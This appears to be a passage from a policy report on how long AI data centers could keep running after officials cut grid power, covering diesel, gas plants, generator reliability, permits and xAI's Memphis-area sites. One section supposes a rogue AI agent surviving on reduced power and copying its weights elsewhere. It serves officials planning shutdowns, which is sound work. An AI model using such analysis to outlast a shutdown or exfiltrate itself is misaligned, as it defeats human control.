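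The operator also has to turn the unused racks off completely. Pausing the work on all the chips would still leave a load of 20 to 25 MW, and the fuel would last only 8 to 10 days, not counting any loss of efficiency.

Cooling and network equipment may need nearly as much power for a few racks as for a full hall. If pumps, fans, storage and network switches used 3 MW of the 7 MW, only 4 MW would reach the processors, and if they used all 7 MW, no computing could run. An inspector should ask what the site's lowest practical load is and whether staff have ever run it at that load.

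Some sites may back up their supporting equipment but not their processors. In supercomputing centers, storage and network equipment usually has redundant power supplies, according to Uptime Institute's *HPC supercomputing and traditional enterprise IT facilities operate very differently*. If the Port Washington generators feed mainly such equipment, the AI processors there would stop when grid power was cut, however long the diesel lasted.

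### What a slowed cluster could still do

If 5 of the 7 MW reached the computers, the site could run about 25 Vera Rubin racks, with a total of 1,800 processors. Whether that matters depends on what the AI system is doing.

Slowing down a training run would gain nothing, because the fuel limits the total amount of computing. Running 25 racks for 29 days would achieve no more than running the full cluster for two days. A company that wanted to preserve the run would do better to save a checkpoint, shut down and keep the diesel.

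An AI agent attacking other computers could benefit much more, because it may need time more than processors. A single rack can hold a complete copy of a large model and work on many tasks at once, so 25 racks could probably run hundreds of copies of an agent, if not thousands. Sending the model's weights to another data center would take even less power, since that requires only storage and a network connection. For an agent like the one in the Brown University white paper, a month at 7 MW could be far more useful than two days at 100 MW.

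Customers would notice the reduction, because 25 racks could serve only a small share of a large company's users. The company could still keep the model available to a few important customers or to its own staff.

### How often generators fail

Marqusee and Stringer (2023), in *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems*, used field records to estimate how reliable backup generators are. They recommend assuming that a well-maintained diesel generator fails to start 0.9 to 1.0 percent of the time. Once running, it lasts 1,100 hours on average before failing. Assuming a constant failure rate, the chance that it keeps running for t hours is e^(−t/1,100), or about 96 percent for two days. Including failures to start, a single generator has a 73 percent chance of lasting two weeks.

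Poor maintenance makes generators much less reliable. In a study of 147 badly maintained generators in Hong Kong, 1.65 percent of attempts to start failed, and the generators ran for an average of 61 hours before a failure. At that rate, more than half of a site's generators would fail within two days.

Generators fail for many reasons, including weak starter batteries, clogged fuel filters, cooling leaks and faulty controls. Too little testing can leave these problems undiscovered. The American standard for emergency generators calls for monthly tests and an annual test at full load, but Shea notes that a surprising number of owners skip the full-load test.

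At these rates, a site with 40 well-maintained generators and no spares could expect about two failures in the first two days. The chance that all 40 start and run for those two days is about 12 percent. Repairs average 37 hours, including the time to get parts, so staff could get some units running again during a longer outage.

*Impact of Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability on Microgrids and Building-Tied Systems* compares separate and connected generators over a two-week outage. Generators that share the load over a local network have at least a 93 percent chance of powering every building on a site, compared with at most 20 percent for generators that each serve one building, even with two per building.

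These figures matter more to an owner who wants to keep every computer running than to an official who wants them all to stop. In a site with a generator for each pod, a failure usually stops only that pod. An operator who needs only 7 MW could run three 2.5 MW generators and keep 37 in reserve. Even at the Hong Kong failure rate, the 40 generators would run for a combined total of about 2,400 hours, enough to keep three going for about a month. Officials therefore can't count on mechanical failures to stop a slowed cluster before its fuel runs out.

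The calculations assume that generators fail independently. A delivery of contaminated diesel, a fault in a shared control system or a flood could stop many at once.

### How diesel backup performed in long outages

A site can have diesel and still be unable to use it. In October 2012, Hurricane Sandy flooded basements in lower Manhattan, including some that housed fuel pumps for generators on higher floors. At 75 Broad Street, staff and customers of the hosting company Peer 1 carried diesel up 17 flights of stairs in buckets to keep a generator running. A five-gallon bucket holds enough fuel for about 70 kWh, so a 1 MW load needs about 14 buckets an hour. A 100 MW site would need about 1,400, so carrying fuel by hand could not keep a large AI cluster running at full power.

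The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, was a broader test of backup power. Catalonia lost power at 12:33 p.m. and had fully recovered it by 7:45 the next morning, according to Catalan News' *Catalonia recovers 100% of its electrical power after outage affecting Spain* (2025). Chemistry World's *Research centres weather unprecedented blackout in Spain and Portugal* reports that some regions had no power for almost 24 hours, and that batteries and diesel generators protected most research centers' data and equipment.

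Data centers in both countries also avoided the worst effects by running on diesel, according to a second trade report republished by BeBeez. Equinix, a large data center company, said its sites there stayed fully operational throughout. This is good evidence that well-equipped sites can last most of a day without the grid, but weaker evidence about refuelling, because a site with a typical 24 to 48 hours of diesel could have managed without a delivery.

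In 2026, the off-grid site in Virginia ran on its diesel generators for 24 hours after its gas turbines failed. On July 3 of that year, when a heat wave pushed the temperature to 102°F, Digital Realty started generators at a data center in Ashburn, Virginia, under a PJM program that rewards customers for reducing their demand on the grid. Business Insider's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center as a heat wave* (2026) describes photographs of the smoke. The generators could evidently run in severe heat.

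In Lebanon, the public supply fails so often that most of the country's internet infrastructure uses generators as a primary source of electricity, according to the Internet Society. Those installations are much smaller than an AI cluster, but their operators have shown that diesel can serve as an everyday supply if fuel keeps arriving. None of these cases involved an AI cluster of 100 MW or more running on diesel for longer than a day.

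### Limits on running hours

Air pollution rules restrict how often data centers may run their generators, but they probably would not limit generator use during an ordered disconnection from the grid. To count as an emergency engine under federal rules, a generator must stay within limits on its non-emergency hours (EPA, 2022). The law firm Sidley (2025) puts the limit at 100 hours a year, of which an owner can use up to 50 for paid programs that support the grid, under certain conditions. There is no limit on hours in an emergency, and the federal definition of an emergency covers an interruption of the utility's supply.

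State permits often also limit annual fuel use or pollution. Wisconsin's draft permit for Port Washington would let the site burn 324,000 gallons in any 12 months, enough to run all 45 generators at full output for about 53 hours. Vantage describes this as 50 hours per generator, according to Ozaukee Press' *Generator permit latest front in data center fight*. Georgia EPD, the state's environmental regulator, proposed a cap of 927,643 gallons for another site. That much fuel would run a 100 MW load for about five and a half days.

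The Indiana permit for New Carlisle instead limits how many tons of pollution the generators can emit. At the emission rates in the permit, and if the exhaust filters are warm and working, Amazon could run all 234 generators at full output for about 8 to 17 days a year, depending on the make of engine. The company says its generators there run for about ten hours a year on average, mostly for tests and maintenance, so nearly all of this allowance is normally available.

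A slowed cluster would burn much less fuel and could take far longer to reach a cap. At 7 MW and 70 gallons per MWh, the Port Washington allowance would last about 27 days. But running every engine at low load could use up a pollution cap faster, because the exhaust may not get hot enough for the filters to work. The Indiana permit uses an assumed nitrogen oxide emission rate per gallon that is about 12 times as high until an engine's exhaust system reaches 572°F.

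Clean Wisconsin's *Vantage Air Permit Comments* (2026) supported the fuel limit and asked the state to also prohibit Vantage from using the generators in paid grid programs or during brief voltage disturbances. The stricter permit would still have allowed them to run in a real outage.

Diesel exhaust gives the neighbors good reason to care how long the generators run. Levens (2026), in *Critics fume over diesel generator health concerns at AI data center*, reports an analysis for Midwest Environmental Advocates, a law center that opposes the permit as drafted. The analysis estimated that all 45 Port Washington generators running together would emit more than 2,407 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour, about 37 times as much as a nearby 1,150 MW gas plant, and that pollution could exceed the national one-hour standard up to 10 miles away. Disconnecting a site from the grid without also stopping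 its generators could therefore expose thousands of people to diesel exhaust while the AI system keeps running.

None of these limits physically stops a generator, which can run past its permitted hours as long as it has fuel. An owner who breaks a limit risks a penalty later, though under the Indiana permit Amazon can cite an emergency as a defense if it has followed the permit's emergency rules. Regulators may also be slow to find out. Amazon has to report its emissions within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so Indiana might not learn about a limit exceeded in January until the end of April.

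## Weeks or longer: gas plants on site

A data center with its own gas plant can run for as long as gas keeps arriving, so its owner depends on a pipeline company instead of an electric utility. If the plant can run without a grid connection (island operation), cutting that connection may not affect the computers at all.

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Data centers use three kinds of machine to make electricity from gas. In a turbine, hot gas from a burner spins blades. A piston engine works much like the one in a car but is far bigger. A fuel cell makes electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning the gas. Nearly all the fuel cells on order for AI sites come from Bloom Energy, whose cells work at several hundred degrees Celsius.

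The turbine and engine sizes in the table come from Holbrook and colleagues, as does the time for aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted for power plants. The other entries are typical values, and individual models vary.

| Machine | Size of one unit | Time to full output | Following the load | Starting without the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–115 MW | 5–8 minutes | Good over minutes, poor within a second | Needs a small generator or battery to spin it up |
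| Industrial turbine | Tens of MW | About 10 minutes | Similar | Similar |
| Heavy-duty turbine | About 400 MW | Half an hour, or hours with a steam turbine attached | Slower | Needs a large starting supply |
| High-speed piston engine | 0.5–4.5 MW | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | Good in small steps | Easy, with batteries or compressed air |
| Medium-speed piston engine | 5–20 MW | 2–10 minutes | Good in small steps | Fairly easy, with compressed air |
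| Solid-oxide fuel cell | About 0.3 MW | Hours from cold | Slow without added storage | Needs outside power to heat up |

An accidental failure is less likely to stop a plant with many small units, because each unit supplies little of the power. Such a plant can also run a small part of the site efficiently. Two 4 MW engines could power a cluster that the operator had slowed until it drew 7 MW, while a 400 MW turbine would waste most of its fuel at that load.

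Turbines also pollute more at low output. According to Holbrook and colleagues, modern low-emission turbines stay within their emissions limits only above roughly half of full output, or about 35 percent with upgrades. An operator could still run one below that level, but might break the site's air permit.

A gas plant won't have to shut down for maintenance within weeks. In Caterpillar's example schedule for its engines, the first large service comes after 20,000 running hours, or about two and a half years of nearly continuous use. Smaller jobs come up more often, but staff can do them on one engine while the others run.

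### OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County

One of the largest engine plants is at Stargate Frontier, a campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. On November 19, 2026, the state gave the power company VoltaGrid a permit for 620 gas engines there, totaling 2,582 MW, as Thomas (2026) reports in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. This permit replaced one for 210 engines and 709 MW.

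Holbrook and colleagues describe the campus as off-grid and say its computers will use 1.4 GW. If cooling and losses add 20 percent, the total load will be about 1.68 GW. The permitted plant could then power the whole campus with more than 200 of its 620 engines out of service.

It is unclear whether any of the campus is running yet. On September 10, Holbrook and colleagues expected operations to begin "imminently". On October 18, Thomas described construction as well underway but did not report any computers in use. The first permit already allowed enough engines for about 590 MW of computers, so VoltaGrid didn't need the new permit to power the first buildings. An official should treat Frontier as a construction site where some AI processors may already be running.

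If the campus is off-grid when it opens, an official would need to know how much gas its engines use and where else that gas could come from.

### How much gas a large site burns

At the Nexus Hubbard campus, 150 million cubic feet of gas a day can run about 750 MW of engines, or about 0.2 million cubic feet a day per megawatt. At that rate, a 1 GW load would take 200 million cubic feet a day, and Frontier would take about 336 million at its estimated full load. Small turbines are less efficient than large engines and can need a quarter more gas for the same power.

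A site can't easily store that much. Cooling natural gas to about −162°C turns it into a liquid, LNG, with roughly one six-hundredth of the volume. One gallon of LNG gives about 83 cubic feet of gas, so a day's supply for 1 GW is 200 million ÷ 83, or about 2.4 million gallons. A road tanker carries around 10,000 gallons, so delivering that supply would take about 240 truckloads a day, or one every six minutes. Running the same site on diesel would take about 200 truckloads a day.

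Gas utilities build LNG tanks, and a large one holds about a billion cubic feet of gas, enough to supply 1 GW for five days. But such a tank is a major industrial project, with its own safety zone and equipment to handle the gas that constantly boils off. Diesel keeps in an ordinary tank, so an owner who wants a day or two of reserve fuel will usually find it simpler.

The pipe also stores some gas. A ten-mile stretch of 24-inch pipe at 800 pounds per square inch holds about 10 million cubic feet. If the plant could use half of that before the pressure fell too low, it could generate 1 GW for about 36 minutes after the supply stopped. Engines can generally use more of the gas than turbines, because engines work at much lower gas pressure.

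A cluster slowed to 7 MW would burn 1.4 million cubic feet of gas a day, so the same 5 million cubic feet in the pipe would last about three and a half days. Fewer than two LNG tankers a day could then keep it running. If a large cluster had no other fuel, stopping the pipeline would therefore shut down most of it within an hour or so, but the part that remained could keep an AI agent working for days.

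### Firm contracts and second supplies

A plant with interruptible supply may lose its gas on the coldest days, when homes and power plants need the most gas. A firm contract is safer, but Holbrook and colleagues note that it specifies where the gas enters and leaves the pipeline, and sometimes a minimum pressure. An owner with plenty of gas under contract can still be unable to use it if it arrives at the wrong place or at too low a pressure for the turbines.

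Even a firm contract can't guarantee delivery when gas production fails. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, wells and processing plants froze or lost electricity, and many gas power plants ran short of fuel. A regional blackout could likewise stop some off-grid data centers by cutting power to the equipment that supplies their gas. Disconnecting one campus from the grid wouldn't have this effect, because the pumping stations along the pipeline would still have power.

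Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public lists fuel price shocks and pipeline constraints as risks, according to Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout*. At Project Jupiter in New Mexico, the pipeline company now promises gas by February 1, 2027, but Holbrook and colleagues expect April or May. Oracle has declared force majeure at the campus, blaming the disruption on events outside its control. Rao (2026) reports in *Oracle force majeure on US data center showcases AI infrastructure risks* that Oracle may try to delay its lease payments because officials have held up permits needed to power the site.

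Owners can protect themselves in several ways, and each one gives an official something else to check:

- A second pipeline helps if it draws on a separate supply. Two pipes that branch off the same main line can both lose pressure when that line fails.
- Trucks can bring gas as LNG or in high-pressure cylinders. A trailer of compressed gas holds perhaps 400,000 cubic feet, so a 1 GW site would need about 500 a day, but a 7 MW load would need only three or four.
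- A dual-fuel engine or turbine can switch from gas to diesel, often without stopping. Its diesel tanks then set its runtime once the gas is gone.
- Ordinary diesel generators can stand behind the gas plant, just as they stand behind the grid at other sites.

A data center with its own gas plant and full diesel backup is therefore at least as hard to shut down as a grid-supplied one with the same diesel. The authorities would have to cut off the gas first, and the site would still have all its diesel.

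### Why running as an island is hard

When a large load disconnects from a power grid, the spinning parts of thousands of machines resist the rise in frequency. This resistance, called inertia, gives the machines' controls time to reduce the fuel supply. A plant in island operation has only the inertia of its own machines.

Frequency changes at a rate of 60 × P ÷ (2 × E) hertz per second, where P is the sudden surplus or shortage in megawatts and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines, in megawatt-seconds. A 1,000 MW plant might store 2,000 megawatt-seconds. If the computers' demand suddenly falls by 500 MW, the frequency starts rising by 60 × 500 ÷ 4,000 = 7.5 hertz per second. In about a quarter of a second it would be 2 hertz too high, and many generators shut off at that level to prevent damage. When 3,800 MW of data centers left the much larger eastern grid in July 2026, the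 frequency peaked less than a tenth of a hertz above normal.

AI training can cause these swings because its processors start and stop work together. Shannon Miller, who runs the generator company Mainspring Energy, says half the load of a gigawatt site can turn off and on every few seconds (Malik 2026, *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*). Drew Baglino, whose company is developing equipment to manage the swings, says demand can also jump to 50 percent above a site's design capacity for a split second. Both sell products for this problem, so they have a reason to describe bad cases. But Holbrook and colleagues report swings of 10 to 20 MW several times a second at xAI's first Memphis site, which would be severe for any plant of a few hundred megawatts.

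Short circuits are the other difficulty. Circuit breakers detect a short circuit by the surge of current it draws. On a grid, many generators supply that surge, but an island has to supply it alone. Holbrook and colleagues say engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their normal current into a short circuit, but the electronics on batteries, solar panels and fuel cells limit them to about 1.2 to 2 times. If an island has only batteries, solar panels or fuel cells, a breaker may not detect the short circuit, and a problem in one circuit could spread to the rest of the site.

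### Batteries, flywheels and spare units

Operators usually handle load swings by putting fast energy storage, such as batteries, between the computers and the generators. Batteries can absorb a surplus or fill a shortage within a fraction of a second, while the engines change their output more gradually. Liberty Energy, which builds power plants for data centers, says the batteries at its clients' sites average half the power capacity of the gas plant, or 500 MW for a 1,000 MW plant.

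A heavy flywheel can also supply short bursts of power. A synchronous condenser spins like a generator but has no engine. It adds inertia and can deliver the surge of current that circuit breakers need to trip, so it is especially useful beside fuel cells.

Bloom's fuel cells use supercapacitors, which store less energy than batteries but release it very quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a site needs about 2 MW of supercapacitors for every 3 MW of fuel cells. At that ratio, Project Jupiter's planned 2,450 MW would need about 1,600 MW of supercapacitors, while the largest existing example they cite is 58 MW. The design may well work, but nobody has tested it near that size.

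Operators can also smooth the load by using software to give idle processors useless calculations, so that they keep drawing power. This wastes electricity and works only while that software keeps running. If a crash or an order to stop the model suddenly halted most of the chips, a plant that relied on this method could face the swing in load that the method was meant to prevent.

Spare generators protect against the failure of a single machine. They are easy to provide if the plant uses small engines, but expensive if it uses big turbines. They don't help when a fault in the controls or fuel supply shuts down the whole plant.

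### What happens when the utility disconnects the site

Cutting the grid connection changes nothing at a site already in island operation. At a site that was drawing power from the grid or sharing the grid's inertia, the result depends on how much power was flowing through the connection and how quickly the on-site plant can adjust.

If a plant produces 1,200 MW and its campus uses 1,000 MW, the other 200 MW goes to the grid. When the utility opens the connection, the plant is producing 200 MW too much. With 2,400 megawatt-seconds of energy stored in its spinning machines, the frequency starts rising by 2.5 hertz per second. Large batteries could absorb the surplus while the engines reduce their output. Without them, some generators might shut off automatically, or trip, and if too many did, the rest could become overloaded and trip too. A site that was importing power would have too little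 and must cut its load almost at once.

A plant designed for island operation shouldn't trip. Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026), in *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*, used detailed electrical simulations to study a campus that starts off-grid and connects later. They found that gas generators and grid-forming batteries could reliably support the campus in its early stages. In their plan, the grid connection arrives after about four to five years, and the owner usually keeps a smaller gas fleet so the campus can separate again if the grid fails. The simulations show that a good design can work, but they can't establish whether a particular site has one.

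If the plant trips, the computers may keep running on the UPS until diesel generators take over, which can happen within half a minute. Without diesel, a UPS with five minutes of battery would probably run out before an aeroderivative turbine that takes eight minutes to restart had reached full output. The same batteries could last long enough if the operator first cut the load to a quarter. Small engines could be running again within seconds if the fault that stopped them had cleared.

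If a plant has ever run without the grid at close to full load, an official should assume it will do so again.

### Wear on the machines

Some of the equipment is wearing out early. Almost all of the more than three dozen power experts interviewed for Malik's report, in the United States and Europe, said the physical strain was evident. Several described cranks breaking off small gas engines, and others described cracked turbines at data centers in Britain and at xAI's site in Memphis. Batteries that operators installed to absorb the swings have sometimes needed replacing within months or even weeks.

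Latitude Media also reports that established power companies are getting more and more calls from data center developers who have broken their turbines and lack the staff to repair them. This suggests that some of the trouble comes from inexperience and should ease with practice.

Developers can also take more time over the design. An AI campus that Chevron and Joulent are developing for Microsoft in West Texas will start receiving power in 2028 instead of 2027, partly because the engineers needed longer to reach Microsoft's target of 99.999 percent reliability. That target allows about five minutes without power a year. A person involved in financing data centers told Malik that some are running closer to 80 percent of the time. The other 20 percent would equal 73 days a year of total shutdown, but it more likely includes many days when only part of a site is down.

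This wear makes a gas plant less dependable for its owner, but an official can't use it to reliably predict when the site will stop. A plant that has an outage every month might still run for four weeks after losing grid power. A breakdown also won't stop the site for good if staff can repair the machines and restart them.

### The Virginia outage of July 2026

VA2, a Vantage data center in Sterling, Virginia, is the best public example of an AI-era gas plant failing completely. It is the only one of Virginia's more than 600 data centers that powers itself, according to Wittenberg (2026), in *Emails show how Virginia regulators downplayed data center health concerns*. A Vantage witness testified that the site operates "completely independent of the grid" and sits above a large, high-pressure gas line, according to Citizen Portal's summary.

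According to Cleanview, the site's permit allows eight gas turbines of 16.5 MW each, or 132 MW in all. It also covers 40 diesel generators of 2.75 MW each, two more for starting the turbines without outside power, and nine older ones. The 40 main diesel generators can produce 110 MW together, so they could replace most of the gas plant's output.

On July 16, 2026, a power failure took the turbines out of service. Vantage confirmed that it ran the diesel generators for almost 24 hours (Williams, 2026, *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*). One neighbor measured 60 decibels at his property line, above the county's nighttime limit of 55, and left home because of the fumes. Wildfire smoke from Canada had already made the air dangerous.

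The neighbor complained to Michael Rolband, who heads the state's environmental agency. Rolband replied that the agency had "no regulatory authority to stop these actions" because they were a response to an emergency. This suggests that pollution rules won't shut down backup generators during a power cut, so an official who wanted to stop them would need some other legal power.

The failure resembled what would happen if the authorities stopped the gas to VA2. All eight turbines were out and the site had no grid supply, but it kept running on diesel. At full output, the 40 main generators would have burned about 185,000 gallons in that time. The outage didn't test how long the site could last, because many data centers store at least a day of fuel.

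The July outage also shows the limits of spare units. If one of the eight turbines breaks, the others can make up for it, but whatever went wrong in July shut down the whole plant.

### The outages at Abilene

The outages at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, are weaker evidence about gas power because the campus also has a grid supply. Its developer, Crusoe, built a 300 MW gas turbine plant to supplement limited utility power for the first 1.2 GW of the campus, as Saxena (2026) explains in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink*. Axios reports that problems with power and cooling equipment took the campus offline for days at a time, and presents this as a warning about off-grid data centers.

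Cooling problems seem to have caused at least some of the trouble. Winter weather early in 2026 disrupted parts of the liquid cooling system and put several buildings out of service for days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*. Latitude Media also mentions technical problems with the gas turbines, which it describes as backup, but doesn't link the problems to a particular outage.

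Disconnecting Abilene from the grid would remove most of its power. If the 300 MW gas plant could run without the grid and the site's controls cut the excess load in time, the plant could power about a quarter of the first 1.2 GW. That is still enough for a very large AI cluster, which could run for as long as gas arrived. If the plant shut down instead, any computers without other backup would stop until staff restarted the turbines.

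## A worked case: xAI's sites at Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has two large campuses in the Memphis area that it uses for its Grok models. xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, and SpaceX calls the business SpaceXAI. The first campus, Colossus 1, has a grid connection backed up by gas turbines. The second, Colossus 2, relies on a gas plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Cutting off the grid would remove most of the normal power supply at Colossus 1 but perhaps very little at Colossus 2.

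### Colossus 1: from mobile turbines to the grid

xAI opened Colossus 1 in southwest Memphis in 2024, before the local grid could supply it, and brought in gas turbines on trailers. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* reports that xAI built a gas main to feed them and that they had no air permit. The site was waiting for a large connection to Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city-owned utility. MLGW buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company that belongs to the federal government. TVA approved 150 MW for the site in November 2024, and xAI later planned a second connection of the same size.

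xAI also installed about 150 MW of Tesla batteries, which help to absorb the rapid swings in the computers' demand. They could carry part of the site after a grid disconnection too, but only if they are grid-forming.

The site once had many more turbines than it needs for backup. Earthjustice, a legal nonprofit suing xAI on behalf of the civil rights organization NAACP, alleges that xAI had 35 there without permits. On July 2, 2025, the Shelby County Health Department approved 15 permanent turbines with equipment to reduce nitrogen oxides, according to the Tri-State Defender. Images showed 24 turbines on the site at about that time (Belanger, 2025, *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*). xAI told WREG that its emission controls would make the facility the lowest-emitting of its kind in the country.

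The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group that welcomed the permit, describes the 15 turbines as a secondary emergency backup. If they are the same model as the smallest ones at Southaven, each has a nameplate capacity of 16.48 MW, for a total of 247 MW. Mississippi's records list that model's expected output as 13 MW, which would make the total 195 MW.

The turbines could power the whole site at a load of 150 MW, but only about two thirds of it at 300 MW, and the operator would have to switch off the rest. Idle turbines of this type take about ten minutes to reach full output, so the batteries would have to supply the site until then. Supplying 150 MW for ten minutes takes 25 MWh, a small amount for batteries of this size.

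The turbines' permit expires on January 2, 2027. An official should find out what will replace it.

### Colossus 2 and its gas plant in Mississippi

The original Colossus 2 data center is in the Whitehaven neighborhood of Memphis, about a mile from the power plant. Gaffney explains in *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* that the grid couldn't deliver enough electricity in time, so the company burns gas in Mississippi and sends the power to Tennessee.

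The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes how the plant began. In July 2025, xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) that it planned to put temporary turbines on land its subsidiary, MZX Tech, had acquired. Four days later, MDEQ replied that the turbines needed no air permit because each would stay on a trailer and leave within twelve months. The first turbines arrived on August 1.

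A year later there were 69 turbines, with a combined nameplate capacity of about 1,775 MW. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), which MZX Tech and the state signed in July 2026, lists each one's capacity, arrival date and retirement date.

Meanwhile, on March 11, 2026, the state had issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines. In a statement to the Memphis Flyer, the company put the permanent plant's capacity at 1.2 GW and promised to remove every temporary turbine by July 2027. The state's permit board upheld the permit after a hearing on November 9 and 10, as Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*.

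The agreed order requires the company to retire the temporary turbines in stages. Eleven had an August deadline, and SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026) confirms that the company shut them off. Two more must stop by December 17 and another 14 by December 31. The last 42 have deadlines between March and July 2027. Rozier's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026) reports that supply problems have delayed some permanent turbines, so the state is letting 13 temporary ones run up to five months past their original twelve. Environmental groups told the Memphis Flyer that the order allows another year of illegal pollution.

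If the company kept to the schedule, 58 temporary turbines remained in early December, with an expected output of about 1,430 MW. Some permanent turbines may be running too. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* reported on November 3 that eight turbines with state permits were in use. These are probably among the 41 permanent turbines, since the state treated the temporary ones as exempt from permits, but an inspector should confirm this.

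The campus is also adding buildings too quickly for most inventories to stay current. SemiAnalysis analysts Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, report that a new building in Memphis took about five months and expect another, Gun Range, to take about four. Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, reports that Musk expected Gun Range to be operating by the end of November and a further site, Spam, in December. Gun Range is just south of the state line, so some of the computers the plant supplies will be in Mississippi, where MLGW cannot disconnect them.

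Knuhtsen and colleagues also say that Colossus 2 is getting 5.9 GWh of batteries, almost nine times the capacity of the large battery plant that Williams is building for Meta in Ohio.

The company's plans may make the campus more dependent on the grid. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that Colossus 2 is adding nearly 2 GW in just under a year, but the permanent plant will supply only 1.2 GW. When the last temporary turbines leave in 2027, the company will need to get the rest from the grid or from more generators.

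### How the turbine counts went wrong

In July 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) described emails between regulators and xAI's representatives that put the number of turbines at 59. xAI had acknowledged 27 in January. Two weeks after the article, the agreed order listed 69.

The arrival dates in the order make it possible to check each earlier count:

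| Date in 2026 | Count available at the time | On site, by the order's arrival dates |
|---|---|---|
| January | 27, from xAI | 27 from January 6 |
| March 3 | 27, from an aerial photograph | 27 |
| April 14 | 33, from an aerial photograph | 37 |
| July 14 | 59, from regulators' emails | 67 |
| July 30 | 69, from the agreed order | 69 |

xAI's figure was therefore correct in January. It became badly wrong because 42 more turbines, with a capacity of 1,200 MW, arrived between March 24 and July 15 and the company did not publicly correct it. Of those, 31 came in less than seven weeks. The 59 in the emails had a similar problem. By the order's dates, there were exactly 59 turbines on site on June 9, so the emails were probably accurate when somebody wrote them and five weeks old when the public learned of them.

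The count from the April photograph was too low for some other reason. Four turbines that had arrived by then may still have been configured for transport, or the analysts may have overlooked them among the other equipment.

Thermal images can miss even more. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) describes drone images from January that showed more than a dozen turbines running. This was good evidence that the plant was operating, as the journalists wanted to establish. But 27 turbines were on site by then, so a count from the images would have been too low.

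The air permit would also have misled an analyst. It covered only the permanent turbines, most of which were not there yet, but its total of 1.2 GW looked plausible for a campus of this size.

The capacity is uncertain even when the count is correct. The NAACP estimated that the first 27 turbines had a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. The order lists 27 turbines with a nameplate capacity of 576 MW and an expected output of 505 MW. All 69 turbines together were expected to produce about 1,700 MW at 15°C. On a 35°C afternoon, they would have produced roughly 1,360 to 1,530 MW, based on the losses Occam Edge estimates for gas turbines.

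The state had much better information than the public. According to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality, MZX Tech gave MDEQ lists of the turbines "from time to time", most recently on June 12. An official planning a grid disconnection should therefore have called MDEQ before buying satellite images. But even the June 12 list would have missed the nine turbines that arrived in July. The company must now report every two weeks which temporary turbines it has shut down. An inventory would also need to record which permanent turbines have started up and where the temporary ones go, because Knuhtsen and colleagues say SpaceX is relocating mobile turbines.

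### What each site would lose

The table gives estimates of what each source could supply after a grid disconnection in early December 2026. The estimates assume that the turbines can run without the grid and that the company has followed the retirement schedule. "To confirm" marks information an official would still have to get from the company or its suppliers.

| Source | Capacity | Fuel | Supplier and jurisdiction | Expected runtime |
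|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, grid | 150 MW approved in 2024, 300 MW planned | None on site | MLGW and TVA, Tennessee | None |
| Colossus 1, batteries | About 150 MW | Stored electricity | xAI, Tennessee | Probably one to four hours at full output; stored energy to confirm |
| Colossus 1, 15 turbines | 195 to 247 MW | Gas | xAI's own gas main; supplier to confirm; Shelby County, Tennessee | As long as gas arrives |
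| Colossus 2, grid | To confirm | None on site | MLGW and TVA in Tennessee; another utility in Mississippi | None |
| Colossus 2, 58 temporary turbines | About 1,430 MW | Gas | Supplier to confirm; MDEQ, Mississippi | As long as gas arrives |
| Colossus 2, permanent turbines | 1,200 MW when complete, perhaps 230 MW now | Gas | Supplier to confirm; MDEQ, Mississippi | As long as gas arrives |
| Colossus 2, batteries | 5,900 MWh being installed; output in MW to confirm | Stored electricity | SpaceX; location by state to confirm | About four hours at 1,500 MW |
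| Diesel generators at either site | To confirm | Diesel | To confirm | To confirm |

If Colossus 1 were cut off from the grid, it would lose its main power supply, and any computers that the batteries couldn't carry would stop at once. Its turbines could then restore between two thirds and all of the load within minutes. To halt the site, officials would also have to cut off the turbines' gas. MLGW runs both the city's electricity and gas networks, so it may control both supplies, but xAI built its own gas main, and officials would need to find out where it connects.

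At Colossus 2, the power lost in a grid cutoff depends on how much grid power the campus uses. If MLGW supplies 200 MW of a 1,500 MW load, the turbines could probably replace most or all of that 200 MW. At the fuel rate of a small turbine, generating 1,430 MW burns up to about 360 million cubic feet of gas a day. Few pipelines can deliver that much to one customer, so the supplier should be easy to identify.

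Once all the batteries are in service, they could last much longer than four hours if the operator reduced the load. At 7 MW, the load in the earlier diesel example, their 5,900 MWh would last about 35 days without any gas or grid power.

The state line complicates a shutdown order. MDEQ regulates the turbines in Mississippi but not the original data center in Tennessee. Tennessee officials can inspect that data center but can't order a Mississippi plant to stop. A federal order could cover both states. Because the electricity crosses the border, an official would also need to know who operates the power line and where staff can switch it off.

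### The fight over stopping the turbines

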